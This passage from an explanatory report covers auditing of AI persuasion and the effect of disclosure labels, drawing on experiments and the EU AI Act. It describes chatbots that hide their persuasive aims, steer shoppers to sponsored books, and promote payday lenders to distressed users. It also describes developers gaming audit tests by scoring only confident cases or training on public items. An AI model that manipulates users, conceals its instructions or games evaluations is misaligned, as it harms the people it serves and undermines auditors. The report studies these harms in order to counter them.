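A legal duty might keep companies disclosing information when they lose interest in a voluntary index. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that hadn't, but this may be because open companies were more likely to sign. New York's experience suggests that a legal duty does little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them and the regulator rarely checks.

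### Fixing only what the test measures

Developers can improve a test score without removing the problem behind it. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the independent re-audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident, which left out wrong answers that its customers would also have received.

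Even a real improvement may not extend beyond the task that the auditors chose. Guessing someone's sex, for example, is a separate task from recognising their face. A later American government study examined 189 face recognition programs, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, they wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A fix can also create a new problem. To improve its software, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs, although the people who uploaded them had never agreed to that use.

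Chatbot developers could also train their models on the 600 statements in FAR.AI's test, which is public. Auditors can check for this by also testing models on similar statements that they keep secret. Suppose a model's rate of harmful persuasion falls from 60% to 5% on the public statements, but only from 60% to 40% on the secret ones. Only 20 points of the 55-point drop would then reflect a general improvement. Auditors would need new secret statements for each round, because developers can record whatever is sent to their APIs.

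Auditors could also design their disclosures to show whether scrutiny caused a change. If they found a similar fault at ten developers, they could privately tell five of them, chosen at random, and tell the other five three months later. Before telling the second group, they would retest all ten. If only the five that knew had fixed the fault, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a random choice would pick exactly those five only once in 252 times. If four of the first group and one of the second had fixed it, the result would be much less convincing, since a split at least that favourable would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

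Such a delay would be indefensible if a chatbot encouraged terrorism, but easier to justify if it slightly favoured its maker's fitness app. In the second case, the results would also help show how developers respond when a fix costs them money, which is the largest gap in the evidence.

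## Do users resist influence once they are told of it?

If a developer won't give up a profitable slant, users who know about it may still protect themselves. European law relies partly on this idea. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this should help people make informed decisions about what a system tells them, avoid relying on it too much, and adjust how far they trust it. This assumes that people who know they are talking to an AI will treat its arguments differently. Researchers have tested that assumption several times.

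### What companies have to say

A company must tell people explicitly that they aren't talking to a human, by the start of the conversation at the latest. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice and AI companions. A company can skip the notice only if an average member of its audience would have almost no doubt that they weren't talking to a human, as with a coding assistant sold only to professional developers. Breaking the rule can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

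This notice identifies the chatbot as an AI but does not disclose its aims. A bookshop could greet every customer with "You are talking to an AI" and still have the chatbot push sponsored titles. AI agents that make bookings or negotiate for someone are a partial exception, because under the guidelines they must also disclose whom they are acting for. A political campaign's agent would have to name the campaign but would not have to disclose its instructions.

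A manipulative chatbot that follows Article 50 can still be illegal. The AI Act also bans harmful manipulation, and consumer law prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics.

### Knowing that it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers randomly split participants into three groups. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the argument, told another that a human policy expert did, and told the third nothing about the author.

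The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The AI label had no significant effect on this shift, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it. The data rule out a difference of more than about two points in either direction between labelled and unlabelled messages.

Only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, compared with almost 95% of those who saw the AI label. So the label changed what many people believed about the source, but they were persuaded just as much. However, the word "expert" may have cancelled out some distrust, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views.

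In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label in live conversations during the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each of the 1,500 British participants talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who got no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points as negligible, and their test ruled out anything larger.

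People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who were shown it remembered it. But it gave them almost no new information, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who were shown no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

The two experiments make it doubtful that a bigger or clearer identity label would reduce persuasion much. Nearly everyone in the live conversations already knew the source. Many people who read the written messages didn't know it, but telling them made no measurable difference. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based arguments may be credible whoever writes them. If so, a label might matter more for a message that relies on a personal story, because an AI has no such story of its own.

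Identity labels may still be useful for other purposes. The Commission also wants to reduce impersonation and fraud, which neither experiment tested. Someone who believes a chatbot is a nurse or a new friend could be badly misled about more than the quality of its arguments.

### Showing people the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested an intent disclosure, which tells people what an AI system has been instructed to persuade them of, and how. A third group saw the same card with several additions. The card now included a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, and an explanation that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. It also included the chatbot's main instructions, quoted directly, among them an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds,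 and a banner repeated the warning during the conversation.

Their attitudes shifted by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen, so it couldn't have argued less forcefully with this group. The estimated shift was smaller in this group for all 60 policies.

People who saw the full card reported arguing against the chatbot in their heads more often. They found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, though they weren't significantly angrier. They didn't withdraw from the conversation, and wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice.

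The card also hurt the campaign's reputation. People who saw the full card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it than people who saw only the identity label. These differences were small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But they mean a campaign could lose public goodwill by using a persuasive chatbot, even if the chatbot still won some people over.

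The effect may well be weaker in ordinary use. People who see such a card every day may stop reading it. The card in the experiment also revealed an order to conceal the chatbot's aim, which may have put people off more than the aim itself. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would have little reason to include that order. The researchers tested all parts of the card together, so they can't say how much each part contributed.

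There is also reason to expect a stronger effect on a campaign's website, because a voter who saw the card there could close the page, while participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation.

### Labels on sponsored books

The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives a less encouraging result. Its 2,012 participants chose an e-book, most of them with the help of a chatbot. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers instructed it to persuade, 61.2% chose one. The researchers warned another group that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

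The difference of 5.7 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, but the labels may have had some effect. Based on the published standard errors, the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. They also tested the labelled and unlabelled versions about two weeks apart, so something besides the labels could have changed in between.

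Even so, the labels probably did less than the full card in the campaign experiment. Persuasion had raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points, from 26.8% to 61.2%. Halving that increase would have meant a drop of about 17 points, which is outside the range that fits the data.

Most shoppers also failed to detect the steering. After the shoppers had chosen, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

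| What the chatbot did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuaded, with no warning or labels | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuaded and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People mainly struggled to notice that anything was wrong. When the chatbot persuaded without labels, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but about 80% of the products they named were sponsored. The 35.1% who reported bias in the labelled version may understate how many noticed the labels, because someone who noticed them might reasonably have thought the chatbot was being open about its sponsors and answered that it wasn't biased.

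Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, because the chatbots toned down their sales pitches. A shop would therefore sell more sponsored books by promoting them openly, but one that feared complaints might prefer hidden persuasion, which still led to far more sales of those books than neutral descriptions did.

### Why the full card worked better than the labels

Neither experiment alone can explain this difference, so any explanation is partly conjecture. The most obvious one is that the card explained the chatbot's goal and methods, while the shop's warning said only that the chatbot would promote some products. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers noticed the labels but didn't connect them with how the chatbot argued.

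After the shopping task, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could change their minds once the researchers had explained the experiment. The explanation reduced the share who kept their book by about five percentage points, whether or not people had seen the labels. This suggests that the labels had not already made the persuasion clear, because otherwise the explanation should have had less effect on the people who had seen them.

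The "Sponsored" labels also did not expose much of the steering, because they appeared beside the sponsored books and gave no warning that the chatbot was treating the others unfairly. The chatbots added caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where this happened more. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

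The stakes may matter too. The books cost $10 or less, and the researchers picked the sponsored ones at random from titles that matched the customer's request, so someone who accepted a sponsored book had little to lose and may have been sensible to ignore the label. But people also have nothing to lose by changing an answer in a policy survey, so low stakes alone can't explain the difference.

A more important difference may be that people can resist a political argument by keeping the opinion they already have, while a shopper has to choose something. These shoppers also depended heavily on the chatbot's descriptions because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online, so even suspicious shoppers had little other information.

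Finally, one experiment measured what people said and the other measured what they chose. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to people's bodily signals, earlier studies often found that disclosure more readily changed how people rated AI content than what they selected or shared. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their mind may also be reluctant to admit that it did. If so, part of the drop from 12.6 to 6.3 points would be a change in what people reported rather than in what they believed.

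Warnings can fail to stop an AI from shifting people's opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested slanted ways to finish their text. In a later survey, their opinions had moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift. Most people who had used the biased assistant called it reasonable and balanced, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

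The writing assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions did when shown as plain text, possibly because people find it harder to argue with a sentence once they have adopted it as their own. The European Commission lists text auto-completion among the systems that fall outside the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI, so users of such a tool may not even be told that it is AI.

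The difference in what people learned still seems the most plausible explanation for the gap between the campaign and shopping experiments, though a warning about bias wasn't always enough in the writing experiments. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the book experiment with the chatbot's actual instructions on the screen. If showing them reversed half of the increase in sponsored choices that persuasion had caused, shops would have a good reason to publish more than a label. If the share of people choosing sponsored books barely changed, the type of decision or the way researchers measured it would be a better explanation.

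### Warnings that discredit accurate answers

Disclosure can make people resist a chatbot without improving their judgement, because the chatbot may be right. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this risk with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful and had three rounds of conversation to try to change their minds.

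Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Some of them also read about political donations and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased, and a control group read nothing.

In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who read the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The warning without the material about Altman reduced persuasion by 23%. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. People who read that warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

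The general notice that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect. Like the identity label, it may have given people little information they could use. The effective warnings specified the direction of the bias, and readers already distrusted that direction.

The warnings gave people a reason to distrust whatever ChatGPT said. They can't have worked by helping people spot slanted answers, because ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group. The material about Altman shows how easily someone could create this distrust on purpose. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, while Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both accounts were true, but each gave its readers the impression that the company was on the other side. A politician who dislikes a chatbot's fact-checks could make people distrust it in the same way, without lying.

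If a chatbot misleads people in one political answer out of 20, a general warning that makes every answer equally less persuasive would weaken 19 good answers for each bad one. The warning could still be worthwhile if a bad answer did far more harm than a good one did good, but a warning about a specific instruction or a slant that auditors have found would weaken fewer good answers.

Even the campaign experiment doesn't show whether its card improved people's judgement. The chatbot used facts and evidence, so some people may have dismissed good arguments because they knew a campaign was making them. To find out, researchers could show the same card to people talking with an honest chatbot and to others talking with a misleading one. A good disclosure would reduce the misleading chatbot's influence more than the honest one's.

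### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also protect themselves without knowing whether anyone is steering them. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking experiment, in which the assistant was instructed to favour sponsored airlines. They added a short request to the user's message for the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one.

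This cut the share of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The most resistant of the twelve models still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time.

The user's request did more than the best operator instruction. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's system prompt to make it serve only the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%, whereas the user's request brought it to zero. Asking a model to act as an independent adviser was much less reliable, leaving rates of 20.1% for the open models and 16.5% for the OpenAI ones.

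The table may not be the main reason the request worked, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table also reduced the rates, to 2.4% and 6.5%. A clear rule gives the model less room to favour anyone, but such a rule is easier to write for flights than for novels or political candidates. A user who asked a bookshop's chatbot for a table of thrillers would still depend on it to choose and describe the thrillers.

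The request was also unusually likely to work in this experiment because the model had only two flights to compare, and one was clearly cheaper. If a shop's search tool returned only sponsored products, even a neutral table would contain nothing else. An operator could also instruct its chatbot to refuse such requests. The experiment tested models, not people, so it doesn't show how many users would remember to ask.

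Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. By their keyword count, the ten open models promoted payday lenders to users in financial trouble in 958 out of 1,000 replies. The researchers didn't test the request for a table in this case, and they argue that someone in that much distress can't be expected to compare options. A table comparing three payday lenders could also leave out the best advice, which might be not to borrow from any of them.

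### Checking that the disclosure is true

The card in the campaign experiment described the chatbot accurately because the researchers controlled both. In ordinary use, the campaign would control them, and it could tell voters that its chatbot "answers questions about our housing policy" while instructing the chatbot to win them over. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

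One suggested model is the EU's rules on political advertising. These require political advertisements to name their sponsors and, where advertisers use personal data to target people, to explain the main targeting criteria. The rules don't cover chatbots, but a similar law could require a campaign to publish its chatbot's instructions and the position the chatbot argues for.

Without checks, such a law would favour dishonest campaigns. If the experiment's results hold for real campaigns, an honest campaign would move opinions by about 6 points per conversation and lose some goodwill, while a rival with a false card might still move them by 12 or 13. The false card could even make people less careful than no card, though none of these experiments tested that.

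Outsiders could catch the crudest lies on the card by holding ordinary test conversations with the chatbot. The card is false if it describes the chatbot's information as neutral but the chatbot argues for the campaign's policy in 95 of 100 conversations. An auditor would again need the live system prompt and logs to catch subtler lies. Training can also make a chatbot persuade users, so the card would have to include what the developer rewarded, and an auditor could check that only against the developer's own records.
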